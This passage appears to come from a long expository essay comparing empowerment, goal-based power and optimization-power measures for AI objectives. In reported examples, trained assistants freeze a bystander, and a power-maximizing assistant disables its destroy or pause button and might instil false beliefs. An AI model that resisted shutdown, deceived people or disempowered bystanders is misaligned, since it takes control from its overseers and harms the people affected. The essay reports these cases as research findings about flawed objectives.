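| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not have helped the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

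The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it modelled the bystander as moving at random. Its lower rate in the last row may therefore come from that assumption rather than from a general advantage of empowerment.

The percentages also depend on how Yang and colleagues measured empowerment. They define it under everyone's actual policies, but their algorithm tries each of an agent's possible first actions equally often while moving all the other agents at random, then moves everyone at random for two more steps. A trained assistant can lower the bystander's estimated empowerment by moving boxes or standing in the way, but the estimate leaves out how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move.

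Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals overall.

### A measure of power based on goals

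Heitzig and Potham argue that channel capacity is the wrong quantity for an assistant to raise because it does not measure whether people can attain goals, is calculated as if they used their options perfectly, and provides no way to weigh one person against another.

The objection about imperfect choice is easiest to see with a menu of options that each reliably lead to a different outcome. The person wants one of these outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the goal. They pick the right option e^β times as often as any particular wrong one, which is 7.4 times as often when β = 2.

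| | 6 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the right option | 60% | 7% |
| Empowerment | 2.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 2.58 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.67 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1.09 bits | −1.05 bits |

An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could. One that maximized effective empowerment would do the same, because that measure, though based on the person's real behaviour, counts mistaken choices as influence. Individual power, the goal-based measure from the previous section, is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is six in this example.

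Heitzig and Potham derived individual power from axioms. In their full definition, C is the probability that a person would attain a given goal, reduced by a factor γₕ for each step of delay. The model of human behaviour behind C can include mistakes and social norms. The main requirements for combining the values of C are:

- Adding an unreachable goal does not change a person's power.
- Making a likelier goal more attainable and a less likely one less attainable by the same amount increases power.
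- Delaying all goals equally does not change which of two situations gives more power.
- If a person acts in two unconnected settings, the total power is the sum of the power in each.

Together with continuity and a few similar conditions, these requirements determine the formula, which in bits is I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1. The last requirement produces the logarithm, much as a requirement about successive choices did for Shannon's entropy. Like Shannon's axioms, the requirements show what we accept by using the formula, but they don't prove that it is useful. The formula is connected to performance through C, which is defined as a probability of success.

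The next step combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, their combined power is −0.09 bits. When one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer others who also started with 1 bit can make up for the loss. For ξ = 3, that limit is seven people.

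Two further steps combine these values over time and over uncertain futures, with penalties for uneven power and for risk. The assistant is then more likely to choose actions that lead to higher long-term human power, but it does not always choose the highest. Heitzig and Potham recommend this restraint because the model may be wrong and the measure will miss some aspects of power.

In one of the paper's small examples, people give the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and γₕ is 0.99. The assistant should then ask for confirmation once, which raises C from 0.891 to 0.964. Asking twice would give 0.958. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because its calculation leaves out the possibility of a mistake.

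The approach also has drawbacks. In another example, people can press one button to pause the assistant and another to destroy it. For most settings, the assistant leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce people's power. It also disables the pause button if it expects frequent pauses or if people depend heavily on its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such an assistant might give people false beliefs about each other when that would help them coordinate.

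Under the formula for combined power, each additional person lowers the total unless their power is infinite, which is a problem if the population can change. When ξ = 1, one person with 2 bits of power gives a total of 2 bits, while two such people give a total of 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed population and acknowledge that questions of population ethics would arise in very large settings.

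The calculation needs a model of the world, a model of human behaviour, a list of possible goals and seven parameters. So far, Heitzig and Potham have analysed only small examples, by hand and numerically, and they leave large-scale estimation and tests with people to later work.

### How defenders of empowerment can reply

The objection about fairness applies to how an assistant combines people's scores, not to channel capacity itself. A designer could replace individual power with each person's empowerment in the formula for P. Yang and colleagues' sum is simpler, but it lets a large gain for one person outweigh a total loss for another.

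Defenders can also point out that the quality of the goal-based measure depends on its list of goals. To keep designers from distorting the list, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state a goal. Individual power would then equal empowerment over final states, if delays are ignored. In the hallway with seven switches, a person can flip at most three switches in three steps, which puts 64 of the 128 possible settings within reach, compared with five locations when the doors are open. The switches would therefore give 6 bits and the open doors 2.32, so the assistant would again lock the doors.

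Defenders have a weaker answer to the objection about imperfect choice. Replacing capacity with effective empowerment does not help, as the menu example shows. Goal revelation falls when the menu becomes too long, but estimating it requires knowing people's goals or modeling how they act on them, which gives up much of the simplicity that made empowerment attractive.

A more modest proposal is to keep people's empowerment from falling too far instead of maximizing it. By the theorem in the previous section, people with very little empowerment cannot reliably attain many different goals. A low value is therefore a sound warning, although a high one does not rule out problems. Heitzig and Potham suggest using their own measure similarly, to limit an assistant that otherwise pursues its user's current goal.

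Even a limit of this kind can conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant should not interfere, but it needs some idea of what the family wants to recognize that. Du and colleagues suggested combining empowerment with goal inference. For example, when the goal-inference assistant in their grid was stuck because it had put a block on the true goal, switching to empowerment would have made it move the block away.

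## Optimization power measured in bits

Optimization power measures how highly the actual result ranks by a given goal, while empowerment measures how many different results an agent could bring about, regardless of its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed optimization power in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*.

### Yudkowsky's definition

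The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank all possible outcomes according to the optimizer's preferences.
2. Choose a measure, which is a rule for how much each outcome counts. If there are finitely many outcomes, each can count once.
3. Add up the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

If the second best of eight outcomes happens, two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least as good, so the optimization power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. An optimizer with 20 bits can hit a target that makes up about a millionth of the possibilities.

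Yudkowsky described the quantity as a kind of entropy. More exactly, it is the surprise of a single event (that the outcome is at least this good), whereas entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes. It is also a relative entropy. If eight outcomes are equally likely, ruling out the six that are worse than second best raises the probability of each remaining outcome from 1/8 to 1/2, and the relative entropy of the new distribution from the old one is 2 bits.

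### What the score was meant to measure

Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky wanted to quantify this kind of prediction. The more powerful we think a mind is, the more we expect results that it prefers. Its optimization power is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was at work. He therefore took high optimization power as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work.

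The evidence is weak if we choose the goal after seeing the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so a mind that wanted that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky replied that assuming a goal should shorten our total description of events. Naming an arbitrary sequence as the goal takes as many digits as recording the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, describes such trivial goals as something a good definition should clarify, but not a serious threat to the idea.

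A commenter on the 2008 post objected that the score, like a p-value, depends on the probability of a result at least this good, whereas the strength of evidence for an optimizer depends on how likely the exact result is with and without one. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good at most once in 1,024 trials.

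Yudkowsky also wrote below the post that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. He defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, meaning getting good results on many kinds of problem with few resources. In *Optimization*, he called evolution stupid by human standards because human engineers use vastly less time and material, even though people cannot yet build a butterfly.

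### Counting outcomes or weighting them

*Measuring Optimization Power* begins by counting outcomes but later describes the measure as giving their probabilities in the absence of optimization. These can lead to very different scores. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) adopts the second version and calls these probabilities the default distribution:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

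The discussion below that post gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The room can end up tidy or untidy, and without the robot it would be tidy with probability 1/2,048. If the robot tidies it, measuring optimization power against the default distribution gives 11 bits. Counting outcomes gives 1 bit, because only one of the two possible outcomes is at least as good as a tidy room.

The score by counting also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list 1,023 untidy arrangements and one tidy one, the robot's score rises to 10 bits, but the default probability of a tidy room stays the same. A program whose goal is to print the smallest number it can will print zero, and counting gives it 33 bits if its printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if there is room for twenty. Another commenter imagined adding countless outcomes that break the laws of physics and ranking them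 all last, which would give anything that obeys those laws a very high score by counting.

The definition scores a single outcome, so a lucky outcome can score highly. If one lottery ticket in ten million wins, its holder scores 23 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore also defines the optimization power of an action as the average score of the outcomes it might lead to. By this measure, holding a random ticket scores about two millionths of a bit, while rigging the draw to win scores 23 bits.

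An expected score above zero does not by itself show optimization. Choosing at random among eight ranked outcomes gives an average score of 1.09 bits, and this average approaches 1.44 bits as the number of outcomes grows. An action that always led to the fourth best of eight outcomes would score 1 bit, less than the average for random choice.

### Do the bits add?

The entropies of independent variables add up, but whether optimization power does too depends on how we compare combined outcomes. Suppose two unrelated tasks each have eight equally likely outcomes, making 64 possible pairs, and each ends in its second-best outcome.

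| What "at least as good" means for a pair | Pairs at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good in both tasks | 4 | 4 bits |
| At least as high a total rank | 6 | 3.42 bits |
| Better in the first task, or equal there and at least as good in the second | 10 | 2.68 bits |

The total-rank rule counts two extra pairs, in which one task ends best and the other third best.

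Only the first rule gives the sum of the separate scores. It does so because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. But Yudkowsky's definition requires a ranking of all outcomes, and this rule leaves some pairs unranked, such as a best and a third best result compared with two second best results. Any complete ranking in which doing at least as well in both tasks is at least as good overall must count the four pairs from the first rule as at least as good as the result achieved. The joint score can therefore equal the sum of the separate scores but never exceed it.

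The difference grows with the number of tasks. If ten such tasks each end in their second-best outcome, the separate scores add up to 20 bits, but the score by total rank is 12.5 bits.

Adding separate scores also makes chance look like optimization. A process that chose at random in 100 of these tasks would score about 109 bits in total. If we ranked the combined results instead, random choices would average at most 1.44 bits, however many tasks there were.

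Even where the bits add, the total measures how much optimization has occurred, not how strong the optimizer is. A machine that achieves 3 bits of optimization on each puzzle it solves has a total of 6 bits after two puzzles and 300 after a hundred. Yudkowsky noted a similar ambiguity with Deep Blue, which has to optimize each game separately, although its programmers regard it as a one-time effort.

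### Removing the optimizer from the world

The default distribution describes the outcomes we would expect if the optimizer were absent and everything else were unchanged. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. There are five junctions with three exits each, and only one of the 243 routes leads to the airport. If the default is a driver who chooses exits at random, your friend scores 7.9 bits by getting you there.

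But that default does not describe what you believe. You can't predict any particular turn, yet you are almost certain you will arrive, because you know your friend is trying to get there. If you calculate the score from your actual beliefs, it is close to zero. To get 7.9 bits, you have to ignore your friend's purpose but keep everything you know about cars and roads. You can do that only if you already know which part of the world is the optimizer, so you can use the measure to score a suspected optimizer but not to find one.

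The score also depends on how the optimizer is removed. If a taxi driver would have taken your friend's place, you would almost certainly have arrived anyway, so the score is again near zero, but if the car would have had no driver, the score is enormous.

We also have to describe outcomes coarsely, for example by where the passenger is. A complete description of the world at the end of the trip would include your friend, so that outcome could never happen in a world without them. Its default probability would be zero and the score infinite.

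A reply in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests a controlled experiment. We could set up the same messy room repeatedly, with and without the robot, and record what happens. This avoids having to imagine the default, but it can take many trials. With a probability of 1/2,048, the room would become tidy by itself only about five times in 10,000 runs. The experiment is also impossible in some cases, since we can't rerun the history of life without natural selection.

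### Dependence on the observer

Garrett Baker objected in the same discussion that the measure makes optimization depend on what the observer knows. Learning how an agent works would make its results less surprising, so the agent would seem to be less of an optimizer. Someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew where it would end up might have to conclude that it was not optimizing at all.

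The replies pointed out that the surprise is calculated assuming there is no optimizer. The robot's 11 bits depend only on what would happen to the room without it, so knowing how the robot works doesn't change them. If we became more certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, its score would go up.

This answers Baker's objection about knowledge of the optimizer, but the score still depends on what the observer knows about everything else. An observer who learns that a cleaner tidies the room on half of all days would give the robot only 1 bit for a tidy room. Someone who knew exactly what would happen without the robot would give it zero if it did no better than that and infinity if it did. A finite score above zero requires some chance or ignorance in the default.

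### Easy goals, wealth and resources

Another commenter imagined two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by your standards, and the other gives you a taco. If we count all possible worlds, pressing the first scores as vastly more optimization power.

Changing the default reduces the gap. If the default is that someone presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco 0. The commenter considered changing the default but thought it only moved the problem to choosing the right one. Tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so to choose the right default we must already know how hard each goal is in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

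An undemanding goal also limits the score, however capable the agent is. If a machine's only goal is to stop a fair coin from landing heads, it can score at most 1 bit, even if it destroys the coin and fills the solar system with sensors to make sure.

An early reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how the measure differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. The measure does not separate intelligence from these advantages. A person who learns the password to an enormous bank account can achieve things that Einstein could not, without being any cleverer. Using expected scores corrects for luck but not for wealth, because money reliably improves results. To assess intelligence, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used.

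In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic objected that the definition ignores resources, so a program that tries every possibility would score highest. Armstrong replied that the score already accounts for resources because it depends on what actually happens. A program that is still searching when time runs out has achieved nothing, so it scores zero.

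Armstrong's reply works if we score a whole system, including its hardware, power supply and deadline, but it doesn't give us a score for the program itself. As the critic pointed out, the same exhaustive search can get different scores after ten minutes and after ten years.

Another commenter compared subtraction with satisfiability. Subtraction means finding y, given x and z, so that x + y = z. Satisfiability means finding which variables in a logical formula must be true and which false to make the whole formula true. If each problem has exactly one answer, a string of 20 binary digits, a random guess succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts, so either solution scores 20 bits. The score correctly describes how hard the answer is to find by blind guessing. But subtraction is easy at any size, while nobody knows an efficient method for all satisfiability problems. On large problems, a pocket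 calculator doing subtraction would therefore get the same score as a machine that could solve satisfiability efficiently, which is a central unsolved problem in computer science.

Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this. He thought that how impressive a solution seems to people depends on how human minds simplify a search, so he treated impressiveness as a more complicated idea to be built on optimization power. Separating the two ideas is reasonable, but it means that bits alone do not measure how capable an optimizer is.

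According to a summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, we could divide optimization power by either the resources used or the optimization that had already gone into building the system. A commenter on its follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, objected that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else of value, and what has value depends on the agent's ultimate goal. On this view, efficiency makes sense for intermediate goals but not for the ultimate goal.

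Measuring bits per second would not solve the problem either. When a reader suggested this in a 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power*, another replied that the score would then be proportional to clock speed, but speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold does not make it intelligent.

### Orderings and utilities

Armstrong also noted that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A machine might produce a solution that is 10,000 bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better, and he thought such a machine would be nothing to fear. A commenter replied that the gain would be small because the problem leaves little room for improvement.

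The definition can't distinguish small improvements from large ones because it uses only a ranking of outcomes. To say how much better one outcome is than another, we need to give each outcome a number, its utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, look for versions of the definition that use utilities.

Alex Altair, who has written a series of drafts on optimization, thinks a ranking of states is enough for optimization. In his comments on the 2023 post, he describes it as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, as in natural selection or gradient descent. He thinks utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between actions with uncertain results. In his example, an agent starts in C, one of five states ranked A < B < C < D < E. One action leads to B with 30 per cent probability and to D with 70 per cent. The other leads to A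 with 40 per cent and to E with 60 per cent. The agent cannot choose between them from the ranking alone.

The expected score does favour one of these actions, but for the wrong reason:

| Default distribution | Action leading to B or D | Action leading to A or E |
|---|---|---|
| All five states equally likely | 1.02 bits | 1.39 bits |
| A has 90%, the others 2.5% each | 4.02 bits | 3.19 bits |

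The agent's preferences are the same in both rows, yet the better action changes with the default. Averaging the bits treats them as utilities, although they only measure how rare good outcomes would be without the optimizer. This supports Altair's distinction between scoring an outcome, which requires only an ordering of outcomes, and choosing between gambles, which an agent should not do by average score.

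*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) describes the definition based on an ordering of states as quite limiting without some measure of the states' value, and expresses doubt about its usefulness.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. He called the starting range the basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems theory. His definition doesn't use a default distribution or measure optimization in bits.

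Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program is running, it still converges to 1.414. The basin of attraction is smaller than Flint implies, though. He includes every number the computer can represent, but a guess of −1 leads this program to −1.414, and a guess of 30 makes the numbers grow without limit. A sealed building site with workers, materials and a blueprint is another optimizing system. If we knock down a wall overnight, the workers rebuild it. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push.

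Flint proposed three ways to compare such systems:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a barrier can stop it. If a robot is also there to make sure that the ball reaches the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier.
- **Duality** is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a growing tree has none.
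- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can send the robot's vase somewhere else, whereas a valley has no such setting.

Flint's definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require imagining the world without the driver or the robot. It also excludes luck. A lottery winner scores 23 bits on Yudkowsky's measure but is not an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because nothing would have steered the draw back towards the winning number after a disturbance. The ball in the valley qualifies under Flint's definition but scores zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure if the default already includes gravity. *Defining optimization* notes that most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive, and very simple systems with attractors are neither.

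The definition still requires choices, including which disturbances to consider and how small the target must be. Converting it to bits by comparing the size of the basin with the size of the target would bring back the problem of counting. Suppose we add 100 one-bit memory cells to the square-root program and have it set them all to 0 at every step. The basin becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times larger while the target stays the same size, so the program would gain 100 bits without getting any better at finding square roots.

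## Attempts to derive a measure of optimization from axioms

Shannon showed that only entropy satisfies his three axioms for a measure of uncertainty. In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to derive a measure of optimization in a similar way. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, they noted that information was a vague idea until Shannon gave it a scale that works in many contexts, and asked whether optimization could have one too. In the sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, they listed seven desiderata and argued that no measure meets them all. They presented this as "negative evidence" about whether the analogy with Shannon's theory is worth pursuing.

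### The seven desiderata

Suppose a farmer's crop can fail, do well or do extremely well, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. If she does nothing special, the three outcomes are equally likely and her expected utility is 2.33. Irrigation guarantees that the crop will do well, for an expected utility of 3. An experimental seed fails half the time and does extremely well the other half, for an expected utility of 2.

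A measure OP(P, Q, u) should tell us how much optimization an action involves. P is the default distribution over outcomes, Q is the distribution that the action produces, and u is the utility function. Let U(Q) be the expected utility under Q. The desiderata are:

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in P, Q or u make only small changes in OP.
2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** OP(P, Q, αu) = OP(P, Q, u) for every α > 0.
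3. **Invariance under translation.** OP(P, Q, u + β) = OP(P, Q, u) for every β.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** OP(P, Q, u) = 0 whenever U(Q) = U(P).
5. **Strict monotonicity.** OP(P, Q, u) > OP(P, R, u) whenever U(Q) > U(R).
6. **Convex-linearity.** OP(P, λQ + (1 − λ)R, u) = λOP(P, Q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(P, R, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.
7. **Interesting and not weird.** This one has no formula.

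The two invariance conditions reflect utilities' lack of a natural unit or zero point. Utilities of 10, 16 and 18 would represent the farmer's preferences just as well as 0, 3 and 4, because she would make the same choices among all gambles. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, just as entropy is the average surprise of outcomes.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used "not weird" to mean mainly that adding an impossible outcome to the list should not greatly change the score. They used "interesting" to mean that the measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly. They considered this the most important desideratum and the hardest to make precise.

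### Why the first six lead back to expected utility

According to the main theorem in *Optimisation Measures*, a measure satisfies the first six desiderata exactly when it is the expected utility of Q, shifted and rescaled so that the default scores zero. We can write this as

OP(P, Q, u) = [U(Q) − U(P)] / s(P, u)

where s is a positive number that sets the unit. It can depend on the default and the goal, but not on the action. It must vary continuously, double when all the utilities double, and stay the same when we add a constant to all of them.

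The proof has four steps:

1. By convex-linearity, an action's score is an average over its outcomes, so each outcome must have a score of its own.
2. By the invariance conditions, these scores depend on the preferences that u represents and not on its unit or zero point.
3. For a given default and goal, the outcome scores therefore form a new utility function. By strict monotonicity, it ranks all gambles in the same order as u. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in unit and zero point.
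4. The default must score zero, which fixes the zero point.

For a given default and goal, any such measure must rank actions exactly as expected utility does and preserve the relative sizes of the differences between them. A farmer who already knows the expected utilities of irrigation and the seed therefore learns nothing more from the measure about which to choose.

However, the theorem does not specify s, which determines how scores compare between different goals or defaults. If s is the gap between the best and worst utilities, irrigation scores 0.167. A commenter on the first post suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the default. Irrigation then scores 0.392, meaning it raises expected utility by 0.392 standard deviations. This choice meets the first six desiderata as long as the default leaves some uncertainty about utility.

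Whether either measure is "interesting" is a matter of judgement, so the theorem does not prove that all seven desiderata are incompatible. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel claim early in the post that they are, but later they call the result moderately strong evidence and acknowledge that a well-chosen scale could still produce an interesting measure.

Another commenter on the first post doubted that any scale could work across goals. If one of two identical agents is given an easy task and the other an impossible one, a measure could rate them equally because they are identical, or rate the first higher because it succeeds. The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimization power. The desiderata do not settle the question, because none of them concerns how scores for different goals compare.

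### Problems with the premises

Taken literally, the desiderata contradict each other. Irrigation raises expected utility, so its score must be positive. If we shrink all the farmer's utilities towards zero, scaling invariance keeps that score the same. But when the utilities reach zero, she is indifferent between all outcomes, so the fourth desideratum requires a score of zero. This jump violates continuity. The theorem holds if we exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same value.

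The measure that *Optimisation Measures* gives as an example satisfying the first six also needs a correction. It divides the gain in expected utility by u(x₁) − u(x₂), the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. If x₁ is the good crop and x₂ the excellent one, this difference is −1, so irrigation gets a negative score even though it helps. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities avoids this.

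A reader's comment on *Optimisation Measures* raised a more basic objection. Someone who wants money can take a menial job or rob people at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under strict monotonicity, although the robbery may be much harder to carry out. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were open to dropping strict monotonicity and the zero condition, but thought this would require a clearer idea of what the measure is for.

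The objection is a strong one, because strict monotonicity and convex-linearity do most of the work in the proof. Yudkowsky's original score measures how unlikely a result this good would be by default, so we shouldn't expect it to follow expected utility. The farmer's choices, which use the numbers from a counterexample in the post, show the difference:

| | Nothing special | Irrigation | Experimental seed |
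|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged over outcomes | 0.723 bits | 0.585 bits | 0.792 bits |
| Utility-weighted version | 0.269 bits | 0 bits | 0.404 bits |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0 | 0.392 | −0.196 |

Yudkowsky's score favours the seed because an excellent crop is rare, and it rates irrigation below doing nothing. It also violates continuity. As the farmer's utility for a good crop rises, the score for an excellent crop stays at 1.585 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops suddenly to 0.585 bits.

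The utility-weighted version comes from the first post. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, then calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The score is minus the logarithm of that share. An excellent crop accounts for 4/7 of the total, so it scores 0.807 bits, while a good crop scores zero.

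MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected this version because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. Adding an impossible outcome with a very low utility raises the score, although they wrote that it could make the score arbitrarily small. If the added outcome has a utility of −1,000, the three possible outcomes are 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the worst, so each accounts for about a third of the total. An excellent crop then scores 1.58 bits, almost the same as in Yudkowsky's version. The dependence on an impossible outcome is still a good reason to reject the measure.

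In 2012, Alex Altair proposed that a constant positive amount of optimization should make expected utility grow exponentially. In the setting of *Optimisation Measures*, his tentative formula becomes the gain in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the default expected utility. Adding 10 to every utility lowers irrigation's score from 0.286 to 0.054, so the formula violates invariance under translation.

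### Utility as description length

Another way to express utilities in bits is to turn them into probabilities. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) showed that anyone who maximizes expected utility also minimizes the average length of a description of the world in a suitable code.

The code comes from a model M that gives higher probabilities to better outcomes:

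M(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An ideal code for M uses −log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x) bits for outcome x. The average description length is therefore the constant log₂ Z minus α times expected utility, so minimizing it is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

With α = 1, the farmer's model gives a failed crop a probability of 0.04, a good crop 0.32 and an excellent crop 0.64. Ignoring rounding, the descriptions of these outcomes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 digits. Irrigation reduces the average length from 2.31 digits to 1.64. This reduction of 0.67 bits equals the gain in expected utility.

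Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the farmer's preferences unchanged, but irrigation now saves 1.33 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that these "bits" are just units of utility, so they do not provide a scale for comparing optimizers. Changing α has the same effect as changing the unit of utility.

Wentworth seems to have overlooked this in the comments on his post. A commenter imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states and someone who likes three quarters of them equally and dislikes the rest equally. Describing a state takes 100 bits, or 99.58 if we know that the person likes it. The commenter objected that satisfying this person's preferences barely compresses the world. Wentworth replied that this is an advantage, since the person has a very large target to hit, and that compression gives a meaningful sense of how large a change is. But in his formula, with utilities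 of 1 for liked states and 0 for the others, moving from a random state to a liked one saves α/4 bits. This equals the 0.42 bits in the commenter's example only if α is 1.66, and the theory gives no reason to choose that value.

The average description length also splits into two parts:

average length = H(Q) + D(Q‖M)

Wentworth therefore interprets maximizing utility as making the world more predictable, which lowers H(Q), and making it look like M, which lowers D(Q‖M). Irrigation and the experimental seed each give the farmer a distribution 1.64 bits from the model. Irrigation is better because its distribution has no entropy, while the seed's has 1 bit.

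This also means that a successful optimizer doesn't usually make the world match the model. If the farmer could choose the distribution freely, she would guarantee an excellent crop, which takes 0.64 digits to describe, whereas reproducing the model's probabilities would take 1.12 digits on average. Maximizing utility reduces to matching the model as closely as possible only when the entropy is fixed. Wentworth points out that we can always keep the entropy fixed by adding variables to the description. For example, if someone chooses whether a coin or a die decides the outcome, we can assume that both are always thrown and record both results.

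The equivalence follows from the definition of M, so it is an internal property. Code lengths have an operational meaning only because Shannon's theorem gives the number of digits a code needs, but the farmer has no reason to encode her crops. Wentworth hoped that the formulation would lead to new theorems about agents. He suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston already had the same idea, and MacDermott confirmed this in a comment. Friston represents preferences as probabilities, and his formula for choosing a policy contains the same average description length, along with a term that rewards gaining information.

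An earlier derivation started from axioms. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, required that rewards be real numbers, that more probable events have higher rewards, and that the rewards of joint events add up. For example, the reward for coffee and a croissant should be the reward for coffee plus the reward for a croissant given that one has already had coffee. They proved that the reward for an event must then be

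r = k log(probability)

where k is a positive constant that sets the unit. The formula makes rewards negative or zero, since they are minus the surprise of an event.

The second requirement is the questionable one. Ortega and Braun justify it by saying that a system acts to make the histories it desires more probable. But someone with a lottery ticket would rather win even though they expect to lose. The axioms also don't provide a natural exchange rate between utility and bits. Ortega and Braun show that we can convert almost any list of desirabilities into rewards by choosing suitable probabilities, but this works for every positive value of a scaling factor α. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) calls the corresponding constant in its version of the theorem a conversion factor between utilities and information, and also leaves it arbitrary.

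### Garrabrant's measure

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His idea begins with disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anyone's goals. The optimization in an action is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* uses relative entropy to measure disturbance:

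OP⁺ = min D(P‖P′) over all P′ with U(P′) ≥ U(Q)

Taking the minimum means an agent gets no credit for wasted effort. Irrigation rules out both a failed crop and an excellent one, which makes the relative entropy from the default infinite. But the farmer could reach the same expected utility of 3 with a much smaller change from the default, if the crop failed with probability 1/6, was good with probability 1/3 and was excellent with probability 1/2. Irrigation therefore scores only 0.138 bits.

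The measure depends only on how expected utility ranks distributions, so changing the unit or zero point of utility has no effect. The number of bits therefore does not depend on an arbitrary α. The choice of disturbance measure is still a convention, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mention that there are other options.

Relative entropy is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. Suppose there are two outcomes that are equally likely by default:

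| Chance of the better outcome after the action | Garrabrant's measure, D(P‖P′) | Arguments reversed, D(P′‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 65% | 0.068 bits | 0.066 bits |
| 80% | 0.322 bits | 0.278 bits |
| 99% | 2.33 bits | 0.919 bits |
| 100% | infinite | 1 bit |

D(P‖P′) is the number of extra digits needed to describe the default outcomes with a code designed for the action's results. If the worse outcome never happens after the action, that code has no codeword for it, so D(P‖P′) is infinite. D(P′‖P) is the number of extra digits needed to describe the action's results with a code designed for the default. That code uses one digit for either outcome, so it wastes at most one digit, which happens when the action makes the result certain.

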